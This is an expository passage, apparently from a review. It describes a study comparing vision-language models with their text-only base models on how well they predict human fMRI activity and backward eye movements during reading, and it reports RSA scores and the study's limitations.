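A regression can use information about reading time that has no influence on the model's predictions and little on its geometry. Word length may be an example because it strongly affects eye movements but may account for little of the distance between two sentences. A successful regression therefore does not show that the model treats hard sentences differently from easy ones. Layer disagreement is more direct evidence on that question, if it measures more than sentence length.

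### Vision-language models and rereading

In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Jinzhou Wu and colleagues asked whether learning from images as well as text makes a model process text more like people do. They compared three vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from. Every model received only text during the comparison, so any difference had to come from training.

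The human data came from fMRI scans and eye tracking of 52 adults as they read 148 sentences from five science articles. Wu and colleagues first used RSA to measure how far each vision-language model's geometry had moved from that of its text-only counterpart. Like Abdou and colleagues, they used mean pooling and correlation distance, but they correlated whole matrices and took the median over the layers.

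| Text-only and vision-language model | RSA score | Vision-language model better at predicting backward eye movements? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | 0.897 | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-VL | 0.810 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | 0.952 | No significant difference (p = 0.17) |

Two unrelated text-only models, Qwen2 and Mistral, scored 0.574, which provides a baseline for the scores in the table.

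The last column concerns regressive saccades, the backward jumps readers' eyes make when they reread an earlier word, for instance to resolve an ambiguity. For each of 7,421 pairs of words in the same sentence, Wu and colleagues counted how often a reader's eyes jumped from the later word to the earlier one. They predicted these counts from the models' attention weights. They chose the layer using four of the articles and tested the predictions on the fifth.

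The two vision-language models' advantage was small, but it appeared again when the regression used the layers' vectors instead of attention. It also appeared in a smaller pair of Qwen2 models, whereas predictions of activity across the whole cortex were practically equivalent within all three pairs. As sentences became more visual, the Qwen2 and DeepSeek vision-language models gained a slight advantage in predicting brain activity, but this accounted for only 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences.

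Of the three pairs, Idefics2 and its original language model have the most similar geometries, and they are the only pair that doesn't differ significantly in predicting eye movements. Idefics2's developers made more limited changes to the original model than the other two teams did, which may explain both results. But three pairs are too few to establish that a larger change in geometry leads to better predictions. The vision-language models had also received further training on text, so Wu and colleagues cannot attribute the models' advantage to images alone.

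RSA measured how much the extra training had changed each model, but could not show whether the change brought it closer to human readers. The attention analysis could show this because attention links pairs of words, as a backward eye movement does. Surprisal measures how hard a word is to predict, but does not identify which earlier word the reader will look back at.
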